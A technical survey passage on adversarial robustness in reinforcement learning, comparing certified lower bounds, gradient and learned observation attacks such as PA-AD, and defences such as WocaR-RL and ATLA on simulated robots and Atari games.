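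The other gap would remain even with a perfect network. $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally on undisturbed observations, but the adversary can disturb the later observations too. For example, an agent might be able to go home along a ledge, worth 10, or by a longer road, worth 8. At the starting point, small errors in the observation barely alter these values, so the certified limits are 9.5 and 7.5 and the agent picks the ledge. Once it is there, the adversary can disguise which step leads to a fall, so the agent may earn nothing despite the certified limit of 9.5. Liang and colleagues make the same criticism of per-step limits, that an action can look safe now but lead to a state in which the agent is very easy to harm.

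If the equations of motion are known, one can extend the limit over time. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass a set of possible observations through the policy network to get a set of possible actions. They then use the equations to compute a set of possible next states. Repeating this encloses every trajectory that the allowed errors could produce. Adding up the worst reward in each set gives a lower limit on the return. This limit may be lower than any real trajectory's return, because a single trajectory need not pass through the worst point of every set.

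They trained agents to keep these sets small on tasks such as stabilising a simulated quadrocopter. At large perturbations, these agents had better certified limits than agents trained ordinarily or against gradient-based attacks. The attack-trained agents did best against the attacks they had trained on, but their certified limits were close to those of ordinary agents. At small perturbations, the variant that used sets only for the actor had the worst limits of all. On the quadrocopter, ten training epochs took 2.77 seconds with this variant and 7.92 seconds when the critic used sets as well, compared with 1.58 seconds for ordinary training.

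### A critic for the worst attack

A learning agent usually has no equations of motion, so Liang and colleagues use WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL) to obtain a long-run limit from recorded experience. The exact operator takes a minimum over the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ of actions that an allowed report can induce. WocaR-RL replaces that set with a larger one, $\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{\text{adv}}(s)$, that a convex relaxation can calculate.

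With discrete actions, the relaxation gives a range for each action's score in the policy network. An action stays in the set if its upper limit is above the lower limit of every other action. With ranges of 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 0 to 2.5, the third action drops out because its upper limit of 2.5 is below the second action's lower limit of 3. With continuous actions, the set is a box bounded by the lowest and highest output in each dimension. If two joints of a robot always receive equal torques, the true set is a diagonal line, but the box also contains corners where one torque is high and the other low.

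The extra actions cannot raise the minimum, so one update of the exact worst-case value $\underline Q$ with the larger set gives values at or below $\underline Q$. Further updates cannot raise these values, so the fixed point is at or below $\underline Q$ everywhere.

Small losses add up along the way. Suppose the extra actions lower the minimum by 0.1 in every state, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Each backup passes on the new drop of 0.1 together with the drop $d$ already present in the next state's value, so in the end

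$$d = 0.99\,(0.1 + d), \qquad d = 9.9$$

If the drop per backup is at most 0.1, values fall by at most 9.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same looseness lowers them by at most 0.9. If the limits are loose along one route and tight along another, the agent may give up as much as 9.9 of worst-case value by taking the tight route.

For large problems, Liang and colleagues fit a network, the worst-attack critic $\underline Q_\phi$, to the targets

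$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline Q_\phi(s',a')$$

by minimising the squared error. This needs no attacker and no extra interaction with the environment. The policy then learns from a weighted mixture of the ordinary critic and the worst-attack critic. A robustness regulariser also penalises changes in the policy's output under small changes of input, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. The regulariser makes the set of inducible actions smaller, which brings the worst-case value closer to the nominal one.

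### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only the exact fixed point, computed with a set that contains every inducible action, and not the network that approximates it. A squared-error loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so it doesn't keep the critic below its target. Taking the minimum of noisy estimates adds a downward bias, the opposite of the upward bias in Q-learning, but the critic can still be too high in states seldom visited during training.

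With continuous actions, the critic's minimum over the box has no formula, so Liang and colleagues search for it with 50 steps of gradient descent, which took 18 per cent of the training time. They report that the search converges to a good solution. However, any action it finds has a value at or above the true minimum, so an incomplete search makes the target too high. By the calculation above, missing the minimum by 0.1 at every backup can raise values by up to 9.9.

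It is also unclear whether the continuous-control experiments used a proper superset. Liang and colleagues' printed algorithm uses interval bounds, but in their implementation details they list projected gradient descent (PGD) as the method for bounding the policy network. PGD searches for extreme outputs from inside the region, so the range it finds may leave out some inducible actions, which would make the minimum over that range an optimistic estimate.

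WocaR-RL's critic is thus a conservative estimate by design, and whether it is one in a given trained agent is an empirical question.

### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with PPO as the underlying algorithm. They chose agents of medium performance out of 30 training runs and averaged scores over 50 episodes. The attacks included random noise, two methods based on gradients and two kinds of learned attack, SA-RL and PA-AD. For each learned attack they trained 100 adversaries and reported the most damaging. PA-ATLA, the strongest earlier defence in most of these tests, trains the agent alongside an adversary. The table gives the nominal score, then the lowest average score under any attack:

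| Robot | Ordinary PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 6289 / 3840 | 6032 / 4269 |
| Hopper | 3167 / 160 | 3449 / 1529 | 3616 / 2390 |
| Walker2d | 4472 / 804 | 4178 / 2248 | 4156 / 2722 |
| Ant | 5687 / −2580 | 5469 / 2986 | 5596 / 3164 |

WocaR-RL had the highest score under attack on all four robots, though on Ant its lead was smaller than the variation between episodes. It also trained faster because it had no adversary to train. On Hopper it needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for PA-ATLA.

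On four Atari games, WocaR-RL with a DQN again did best under PA-AD, but it could still lose much of its score. In RoadRunner, its score fell from 44,156 to 8,239 when PA-AD could change each pixel's brightness by up to 3/255 of the full range. An ordinary DQN's score fell from 45,527 to 203 under the same attack.

These scores show that the training helped, but not that the critic's estimates were below the worst case. To check the critic, Liang and colleagues attacked the Walker2d and Ant agents after every 20 training iterations and compared the lowest score with the critic's estimate. Both rose together, but the agents trained on rescaled rewards, so the estimates and scores were on different scales and only their trends could be compared. Even on a common scale, an estimate below the lowest attacked score could be above the true worst case, because a stronger attack might exist.

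A later test of WocaR-RL by another group gave mixed results. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) attacked its DQN version on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. PGD with a perturbation of 0.01 reduced its average score from 0.865 to 0.617, where 1 is the score of an ordinary DQN without attack. Liang and colleagues had used a slightly larger perturbation on the same games and found no loss in two and a loss of about 12 per cent in RoadRunner. Two older defences based on regularisers scored higher under the 2024 attack, at 0.825 and 0.947. On Walker and Hopper, the lowest attacked score of WocaR-RL's PPO version was the best among the five earlier robust methods compared.

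### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation many times and takes the action that most of the noisy copies favour. An adversary that shifts the observation by a small distance shifts the whole cloud of copies, and most of the old cloud still overlaps with the new one. If some outcome has probability $p$ before a shift of length $\delta$, its probability afterwards is at least

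$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \delta/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An action that wins with probability $p_1$ against a runner-up with $p_2$ therefore stays the winner for any shift shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big]$$

This length is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.13.

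CROP, a certification method from 2022, averages the noisy copies' Q-values instead of counting votes. Turning this average into something like a probability requires the lowest and highest values that the Q-network can output, and Sun and colleagues show that the certified radius depends heavily on this range. With average values of 3 and −3 for the top two actions, 100 samples and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is 0.007 if the range is −10 to 10, and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. CROP takes the range from the values seen in sampled episodes. If the network can output more extreme values in unsampled states, the stated radius is too large, and an estimate meant to be conservative is optimistic.

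Sun and colleagues count votes to avoid the problem, since a share of the votes always lies between 0 and 1. They also reduce the damage that noise does to nominal performance. When they smoothed an existing robust DQN without retraining it, its normalised score without attack fell from 0.926 to 0.310. Training a second network to remove the noise before the observation reaches the Q-network brought the score back to 0.929.

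The certified radius of an action, like CARRL's limit, covers only a single step. Another kind of certificate, described in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), treats the entire episode as one random outcome. The agent plays many episodes with noisy observations to estimate the probability that its return is at least some amount $C$. After a correction for the limited number of episodes, the formula above gives a lower limit on that probability under attack, with $\delta$ now standing for the adversary's total budget over the episode. Combining the limits for many values of $C$ gives a lower limit on the expected return.

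If an agent never earns a negative return and earns at least 100 in 95 per cent of noisy episodes, it still earns at least 100 with probability at least 0.74 against an attack with a total budget of $\sigma$. Its expected return is therefore at least 74. This lower limit falls to 36 for a budget of $2\sigma$ and to 9 for $3\sigma$. Long episodes use up the budget quickly, because a shift of length $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps amounts to a total of $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, shifts of 0.01 reach a total of $\sigma$ after 100 steps and more than $3\sigma$ after 1,000.

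This certificate is computed from measured returns, without a Bellman backup, so errors in the agent's value network can't invalidate it. An agent with a very inaccurate value network may earn little, but the certified lower limit on its return still holds. The guarantee applies only to the agent that acts on noisy observations. It holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent, and assumes that the environment behaves as it did during the measured episodes.

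### Training for a higher limit

Agents meant for smoothing usually train with the same Gaussian noise that they will face later. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't directly improve the certificate. Their method, CAMP, rewrites the budget that an agent can withstand as a function of the return one wants to guarantee. For the agent in the example, a guaranteed return of 50 holds up to a budget of

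$$\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(0.95) - \Phi^{-1}(0.5)\big] \approx 1.64\,\sigma$$

The budget depends on counts over whole episodes, which gradient training can't use directly. CAMP therefore maximises a stand-in based on the certified radius at each step. In experiments, it achieved up to twice the certified return of the baselines.

Wang and colleagues warn that the extra loss term can disturb the Bellman error and lead to overestimated Q-values, which slows convergence and can result in worse policies. They use a reference network to learn values in the ordinary way, and train a separate acting network to imitate the reference network's choices while also increasing the radius.

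One can also raise the limit by changing what the agent wants. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, train agents to maximise

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

where $X$ is the return and a negative $\beta$ expresses aversion to risk. With $\beta = -0.1$, a certain return of 10 is worth 10, while an even chance of 0 or 22 is worth only 5.9, although its average is 11. Their certificate uses the same device as WocaR-RL's superset. It replaces the return distributions that an adversary can actually cause with a larger family, all those within a certain statistical distance of the undisturbed one, and finds the minimum over that family by convex optimisation.

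On standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, risk-averse training generally led to higher certified limits than risk-neutral training, especially against large perturbation budgets. As risk aversion in training increased, the limits rose at first and then fell, and the three researchers attribute the fall to overly conservative policies. The pattern appeared whether they certified the average return or the risk-averse measure.

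The smoothing formula may explain why some risk aversion helps. Ignoring sampling error, an agent that always earns 10 in noisy episodes has a certified return of 10 at any budget. An agent that earns 0 or 22 with equal probability has a certified return of only about 3.5 at a budget of $\sigma$, because its probability of earning 22 could fall from 0.5 to 0.16. But if more caution lowers the first agent's steady return from 10 to 3, its certified return also falls to 3.

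## Estimates from above: imperfect attacks and softened objectives

The return under any one attacker is an upper bound on the worst-case value, which is the minimum over all allowed adversaries. Trying more attackers and keeping the lowest score brings the estimate closer to the worst case, but failed attacks don't rule out a stronger one. Sampling noise can also push the lowest score below the true minimum. If a tester trains 100 equally strong attackers and averages 50 episodes for each, with returns that have a standard deviation of 300, the lowest of the 100 averages will be about 100 points too low.

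Training against a weak attacker is riskier than testing against one, because the agent learns whatever raises its return against that attacker. If an attacker always shifts a robot's reported position to the left by the same distance, the robot can learn to add that distance back and score perfectly. An adversary that shifts the report to the right by the same distance then causes twice the error it would have caused before training.

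### Gradient attacks on observations

The cheapest attacks use the agent's own network. One chooses a quantity $L$ that should be high when the agent behaves badly, calculates how $L$ changes with each component of the observation, and moves every component by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

$$\hat s = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one step, while PGD takes several smaller ones and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Both need access to the network's weights but no training or extra experience from the environment.

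*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) sorts such attacks into four types by what they optimise. An attack can lower the probability of the agent's best action, raise the probability of its worst action, lower the expected action value, or move the action probabilities as far as possible from their undisturbed values. All four treat each time step separately, and Sun and colleagues prove that each can miss the strongest adversary.

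The proof for the "worst" action uses a small decision problem, illustrated here with added numbers. An agent at a fork goes left or right with equal probability. On the left, it then chooses between rewards of 10 and 0, and on the right, between 8 and 6. It picks the better option 90 per cent of the time, so left is worth 9 and right is worth 7.8. By the agent's action values, right is therefore the worst action at the fork.

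Now let the adversary shift any action probability by up to 0.4. At the second choice, it can lower the probability of the better option to 0.5, which makes left worth 5 and right worth 7. Left is now the trap:

| Attack at the fork | Attack at the second choice | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.4 |
| None | Towards the lower payment | 6.0 |
| Towards right, the "worst" action | Towards the lower payment | 6.8 |
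| Towards left | Towards the lower payment | 5.2 |

At the fork, the agent does better when an attack pushes it towards its "worst" action than when it is left alone. That action ranks worst by action values that, like CARRL's bounds, do not account for later attacks.

Using the values of the worst possible policy instead doesn't fully solve the problem. In Sun and colleagues' second case, the agent has three actions, with rewards of, say, 10, 5 and 0. Raising the probability of the last action by 0.2 lowers the agent's expected reward by 2 if that probability comes from the first action, but only by 1 if it comes from the second. An attack that maximises the probability of the worst action scores the two equally.

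These proofs show that such problems exist, but not how common they are. In the experiments, the gap was large. On Hopper, the strongest learned attack reduced the ordinary PPO agent's score from 3167 to 160. The same agent still scored 1410 under the attack that changes its action probabilities the most, and 794 under one that first learns a more stable action-value network.

### Learned attackers and ATLA

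SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second network by reinforcement learning to solve the adversary's decision problem. It doesn't need the agent's weights.

The attacker is hard to train because each of its actions is an entire observation, which for an Atari game means choosing a value for every pixel. After 5 million frames of training, SA-RL reduced an ordinary DQN's score on Pong only from 21 to 20, while a simple gradient attack reduced it to −14.

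ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) uses SA-RL for defence. It alternates between training the attacker against a frozen agent and training the agent against a frozen attacker. It aims for the max-min objective, but each side learns only against the opponent's current version, whereas in the Stackelberg training described earlier, the agent anticipates how the attacker will respond.

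ATLA has to train two networks, and Sun and colleagues ran it for 5 million steps on three robots and 10 million on Ant. The version in their comparison also gave the agent a memory and a robustness regulariser, so its scores don't measure the effect of the learned attacker alone.

### PA-AD: choosing the action first

Sun and colleagues' own attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), makes the attacker's problem smaller by splitting it in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which action the agent should be tricked into taking. An "actor", which needs no training, then looks for an observation that produces this action. For a deterministic agent with a finite set of actions, the actor solves

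$$\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a|\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\hat s)\Big]$$

where $\hat a$ is the director's target and $\pi(a|\hat s)$ is the network's score for action $a$. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of among all possible images. It learns from long-run results, so in the fork example it could discover that left is the trap.

If the agent's policy is stochastic, the director chooses a direction in which to change the action probabilities, and the actor changes them as far in that direction as the perturbation set allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest adversary always makes the largest change allowed, so the attacker can ignore smaller changes without weakening the attack.

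PA-AD reduced the DQN's score on Pong to −21, the lowest possible, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 of its range. On RoadRunner, with a limit of 0.0005, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, while SA-RL reduced it only to 43,615.

The optimality proof applies to PA-AD's formulation, but an actual attacker can fall short of the optimum because the director may not learn the best strategy, the actor usually takes a single gradient step, and for randomised agents the actor solves only a relaxed version of its problem. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL reduced an ordinary agent's score to −660 and PA-AD only to −356, even though PA-AD had access to the agent's weights and the PA-AD score came from the strongest of 50 trained adversaries. The return under PA-AD is therefore still an upper bound on the worst-case value.

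### Agents fitted to one attacker

Replacing SA-RL with PA-AD in alternating training gives PA-ATLA. Sun and colleagues tested agents from both methods against both attackers:

| Robot | ATLA agent, under SA-RL | ATLA agent, under PA-AD | PA-ATLA agent, under SA-RL | PA-ATLA agent, under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1232 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 3663 | 1224 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5058 | 2576 | 4872 | 3840 |
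| Ant | 3765 | 220 | 3694 | 2986 |

On Ant, the ATLA agent looked robust against the kind of attacker it had trained with but lost nearly all of its score to a new one. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent did well against PA-AD, but the older SA-RL attack reduced its score by a further 39 per cent. On the other three robots, PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL even to agents that had trained against PA-AD, so differences in the attackers' strength explain part of these results.

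Agents can also become fitted to the size of the attacks they train on. Schott and colleagues fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents against gradient attacks of constant size. Each agent was robust mainly to attacks near the size it had trained on, and less so to much smaller or larger ones.

### Best and median runs

Even with a strong attacker, training may stop at a policy that small changes can't improve although a much better one exists. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, looked for signs of this by comparing the median and the best of 21 training runs with identical settings. The scores are for agents under PA-AD:

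| Robot | PA-ATLA, median | PA-ATLA, best | WocaR-RL, median | WocaR-RL, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2521 | 3129 | 2579 | 3284 |
| Walker2d | 2248 | 3561 | 2722 | 4239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3840 | 4260 | 4269 | 4579 |
| Ant | 2986 | 3529 | 3164 | 4273 |

On Walker2d, for both methods, the best run scored more than 55 per cent above the median. Liu and colleagues infer that worst-case training can find robust policies but often gets stuck in local optima. The spread fits this explanation, but unlucky exploration or too little training could also produce it. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because choosing the highest of 21 results favours runs where the attack happened to be weak.

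### Averaging over the worst adversaries

The objectives so far are meant to capture the worst case but overestimate its value. Others are deliberately set above the worst-case value, because an agent that prepares for the most damaging adversary may give up reward to guard against something that will never happen. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller that is trained against physically impossible conditions and then flies worse in real ones.

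Their method, ROLAH, trains a group of $m$ adversaries that apply forces to a robot's body. The agent maximises its average return against the $k$ most damaging:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I_k(\theta)} R(\theta,\phi_i)$$

Here $R(\theta,\phi_i)$ is the return of the agent with parameters $\theta$ against adversary $i$, and $I_k(\theta)$ is the set of $k$ adversaries against which that return is lowest. If an agent's returns against four adversaries are 2, 6, 7 and 9, the objective is 2 for $k=1$, 4 for $k=2$, and 6 for $k=4$.

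However, solving this formula exactly gives the ordinary worst case for every $k$, because all $m$ adversaries would adopt the most damaging strategy and the average of their identical returns would be the minimum. The softening depends on the adversaries staying different, which happens because they start from different random networks and gradient training doesn't bring them all to the optimum. Setting $k$ therefore doesn't fully control how cautious the agent will be.

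Dong and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished agent. On a normalised scale, ROLAH scored 0.84 on Hopper, compared with 0.70 for averaging over the whole group of adversaries and 0.54 for training against one. On HalfCheetah the scores, in the same order, were 0.52, 0.24 and 0.19. Without disturbance, ROLAH also had the highest scores on these two robots and roughly equalled ordinary training on Walker2d.

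A high average score does not rule out a disastrous result against one adversary. Dong and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently varied group contains an adversary within $\epsilon$ of the most damaging one. Their theorem gives only a minimum size for such a group, so the number required could be far larger than the roughly $1/\epsilon$ adversaries they consider enough.

### Penalising the loss from attack

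Another approach is to penalise the reward that an attack takes away. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the difference between a policy's nominal value and its value under adversary $\nu$, and look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\max_\nu\big[V^\pi(z)-V^{\pi\circ\nu}(z)\big]$$

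where $z$ is the observed state. This differs from the regret in Huang and colleagues' Stackelberg game, which compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment.

Regret alone can reward timidity. Policies A, B and C from the opening example had nominal values of 10, 7 and 12 and worst-case values of 6, 5 and 2. Their largest regrets are 4, 2 and 10, so minimising regret selects B, which is worse than A with and without an adversary. A more sensible objective subtracts only part of the regret from the nominal value:

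$$V_{\text{nominal}}-\lambda\,(V_{\text{nominal}}-V_{\text{worst}})=(1-\lambda)V_{\text{nominal}}+\lambda V_{\text{worst}}$$

With $\lambda=1$ this equals the worst-case value, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives a higher value. Policy A is best if $\lambda$ is greater than 1/3, and the fragile policy C is best if it is smaller.

Exact regret is hard to optimise because there may be infinitely many adversaries and the maximum has no Bellman equation. Belaire and colleagues replace it with a sum of one-step losses:

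$$\delta(z)=R(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in B(z)}R(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(z')\big]$$

The first two terms compare the reward the agent expects with the lowest reward it could get if the true state were a nearby one. Since $\delta$ is defined in terms of its own value at the next step, methods like DQN and PPO can learn it.

One comparison in a motorway driving simulator measured how often attacks changed an agent's action and how well the agent scored. An agent trained with a robustness regulariser changed its action in only 5 per cent of attempted attacks, yet its score fell from above 22 to 4.16. One of the regret-trained agents changed its action in 60 per cent of attempts and still scored 20.1. The comparison involved only six to eight attempted attacks per agent, but it shows that resisting most attacks does not guarantee a high score under attack.

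The sum of one-step losses doesn't bound the true regret. It includes only immediate rewards, and the next state is drawn as if the observation had been correct. If a false reading makes a robot step off a ledge, and that step earns the same immediate reward as a safe one, the computed loss is zero.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, soften the objective further. They replace the worst nearby state with a belief $b$, a set of probabilities for what the true state might be. Adversarial counterfactual error is the nominal value of the observed state minus the value under attack given that belief, $V(z)-U(b)$. Its learnable version is

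$$\delta(z,b)=R(z,a)-\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(z',b')\big]$$

where $a$ is the agent's action. The minimum in the earlier formula has become an average, so a disastrous but implausible state no longer dominates.

The more elaborate belief rule, A3B, checks, for each possible true state, whether the adversary would have sent this report. It runs a 50-step PGD attack from that state and compares how much the attack and the actual report change the agent's action. If the adversary could have done much more damage with another report, A3B gives the state a low probability. Training then subtracts $\lambda\delta$ from the quantity PPO normally uses to judge an action.

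A theorem bounds the difference between $\delta$ and the true error by $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest nominal value and $\Xi$ limits how far the probabilities of the next observation under attack can differ from the normal transition probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 100, in which case $\Xi=0.01$ gives a bound of 99. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless the attack barely changes what the agent sees next.

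A3B scored 4931 on Walker2d under PA-AD, compared with 3895 for WocaR-RL and 3864 for the earlier regret method, and it also outscored both on the other three robots. Belaire and colleagues trained each attacker for 500 episodes, or at most half a million steps at the usual episode length. Liu and colleagues used 5 to 10 million steps and kept the strongest of 108 attackers, so the A3B scores are probably more optimistic. The method also gives up protection against an adversary that chooses its reports differently from what the belief rule assumes.

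### A set of policies instead of one

If the actual attacker is weaker than the worst case, an agent could find this out and behave less cautiously. Liu and colleagues prepare several policies in advance and choose among them according to the rewards they earn after deployment. Over $T$ episodes, they measure regret against the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big]$$

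where $J$ is the expected return of an episode, and $\pi^t$ and $\nu^t$ are the policy and attacker in episode $t$.

The prepared set should leave out dominated policies, meaning those that some random mixture of the others equals or beats against every attacker. Training adds one policy at a time, choosing the one with the largest advantage over the existing set:

$$\pi^{k+1}\in\arg\max_\pi\min_\omega\max_\nu\big[J(\pi,\nu)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}J(\pi',\nu)\big]$$

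where $\omega$ is a mixture of the first $k$ policies. The attacker $\nu$ is the one against which the new policy helps most, not the one that hurts it most. After deployment, a standard bandit algorithm raises the probability of choosing policies that have earned more.

If no further policy would add more than $\delta$, a set of $K$ policies has an average regret per episode of at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}+\delta$$

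for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. With five policies, 1,000 steps and 800 episodes, the first term is about 201, a fifth of the highest possible return. The required set can also be enormous. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls short by at least 1/4 against some attacker. The attacker can swap the two observations or leave them alone at every step, and each pattern of swaps calls for a different response.

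On the simulated robots, five policies were enough for strong results. Under PA-AD, the method scored 5803 on Walker2d and 4312 on Ant, well above WocaR-RL's medians of 2722 and 3164, and it also scored higher without an attack. (An appendix table lists lower medians for the method on both robots, but they are identical to WocaR-RL's best runs, which looks like a copying error.) The same selection algorithm scored only 3158 and 3246 when it chose among ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL agents, so the quality of the prepared policies mattered. Training took about twice as long as for PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

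When Belaire and colleagues switched off adaptation, the score under PA-AD fell from 5803 to 4480 on Walker2d and from 4411 to 2331 on HalfCheetah, where WocaR-RL scored 4148. This weakens the case that the method does well mainly because it avoids local optima.

The guarantee holds on average over many episodes, so any single episode can go badly. Liu and colleagues' agents took up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy against an unknown attacker. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't learn about its attacker by crashing.

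### Limiting the attacker

Schott and colleagues keep a single agent and limit the adversary it trains against. They describe an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. If an attack removes all useful information exactly when the agent is on the bridge, no amount of training will get it across. Under a weaker attack, the agent might learn to cross carefully, and under a strong attack, it might learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route.

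A reward-preserving attack $\xi$ must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between nominal and worst-case value within reach:

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^*_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

Each $Q^*$ is the value for an agent that has adapted optimally to the given conditions. If the nominal value is 10, the worst-case value is 2 and $\alpha=0.7$, the attack must leave the agent able to attain a value of at least 7.6.

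Ignoring a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action when that action's worst-case advantage exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its nominal disadvantage. With $\alpha=0.7$, this factor is about 2.3. Suppose a narrow bridge has a nominal value of 10 and a worst-case value of 2, while a wide bridge has a nominal value of 9. The agent takes the wide bridge if that bridge's worst-case value is 5, but stays with the narrow one if it is 4. If the strongest attack destroys all reward whichever action the agent takes, the safer action has no worst-case advantage and the agent keeps its original preferences.

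The definition requires optimal policies, which a learning agent doesn't have. The practical method instead uses a slowly updated copy of the agent and trains critics to predict its return under attacks of different sizes. A gradient determines the direction of the attack, and the critics help select a size that should preserve the required reward. Even when all states fit in a table and the transition probabilities are known, Schott and colleagues' algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a locally stable solution. The method doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the trained agent's return against the full perturbation set.

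On HalfCheetah, agents trained with $\alpha=0.7$ did best across a wide range of attack sizes. They scored higher than agents trained with random attack sizes, both with and without an attack. Schott and colleagues tested only this robot and used the same type of gradient attack for training and evaluation, so an attacker that plans ahead could reduce the scores further.

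## Training losses that bound the damage from attack

False observations do harm only by changing the agent's actions, so several training methods penalise changes in the agent's output over the whole perturbation set. These methods need no attacker during training, and for some of them a theorem bounds the gap between nominal and worst-case return.

### Keeping the preferred action ahead

A DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a false report changes its decision only if another action overtakes that one. In SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues add a robustness regulariser that measures how close the nearest rival comes:

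$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}}(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the preferred action at the true state $s$, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The inner maximum is negative if $a^*$ ranks highest under every allowed report, and positive if another action ranks above it under some report.

The outer maximum clips the loss at $-c$. If $c=1$ and the smallest lead of $a^*$ over the perturbation set is 0.4, the loss is −0.4, and training can lower it by raising the value of $a^*$ and lowering the rival's. Once the lead reaches 1, the loss stays at −1 and the term no longer affects the network. Without the clip, the network could keep lowering the loss by spreading its values further apart. But the clipped loss still pushes the network to exaggerate differences smaller than $c$, even when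 the perturbation set contains only the true state. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.2, the network can reach a lead of 1 only by learning wrong values.

The inner maximum has to be estimated. A PGD search may miss the worst report, so it gives a loss that is too low, while a convex relaxation gives one that is too high. Zhang and colleagues trained agents both ways on four Atari games and attacked them with PGD, allowing a change of 1/255 per pixel:

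| Game | Ordinary DQN, attacked | Trained with PGD, attacked | Trained with relaxation, attacked | Certified actions, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 0 | 23.7 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 56 | 1006 | 1232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | not compared here | 20,402 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

An action is certified if the output limits prove that no allowed report can change it. The PGD-trained agents had no certified actions in any game, even in Pong, where attacks did not lower their score. In Freeway, the agent trained with the relaxation scored 30 without an attack, while an ordinary DQN scored 34.

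If every action in an episode is certified, the score from that starting point is certified too. Otherwise, certifying the score requires trying every action the adversary might induce. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps produce more than a million trajectories.

### Keeping the action distribution still

A PPO agent that controls a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Zhang and colleagues' policy regulariser, which later work calls SA or SA-Reg, penalises the largest shift in the mean:

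$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

Each term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a torque has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a false report moves its mean by 0.1, the divergence is $\frac12(0.1/0.5)^2=0.02$. This penalty has no margin of tolerated change, so it reaches zero only if the mean doesn't move. For DDPG, an actor-critic method with deterministic actions, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two actions.

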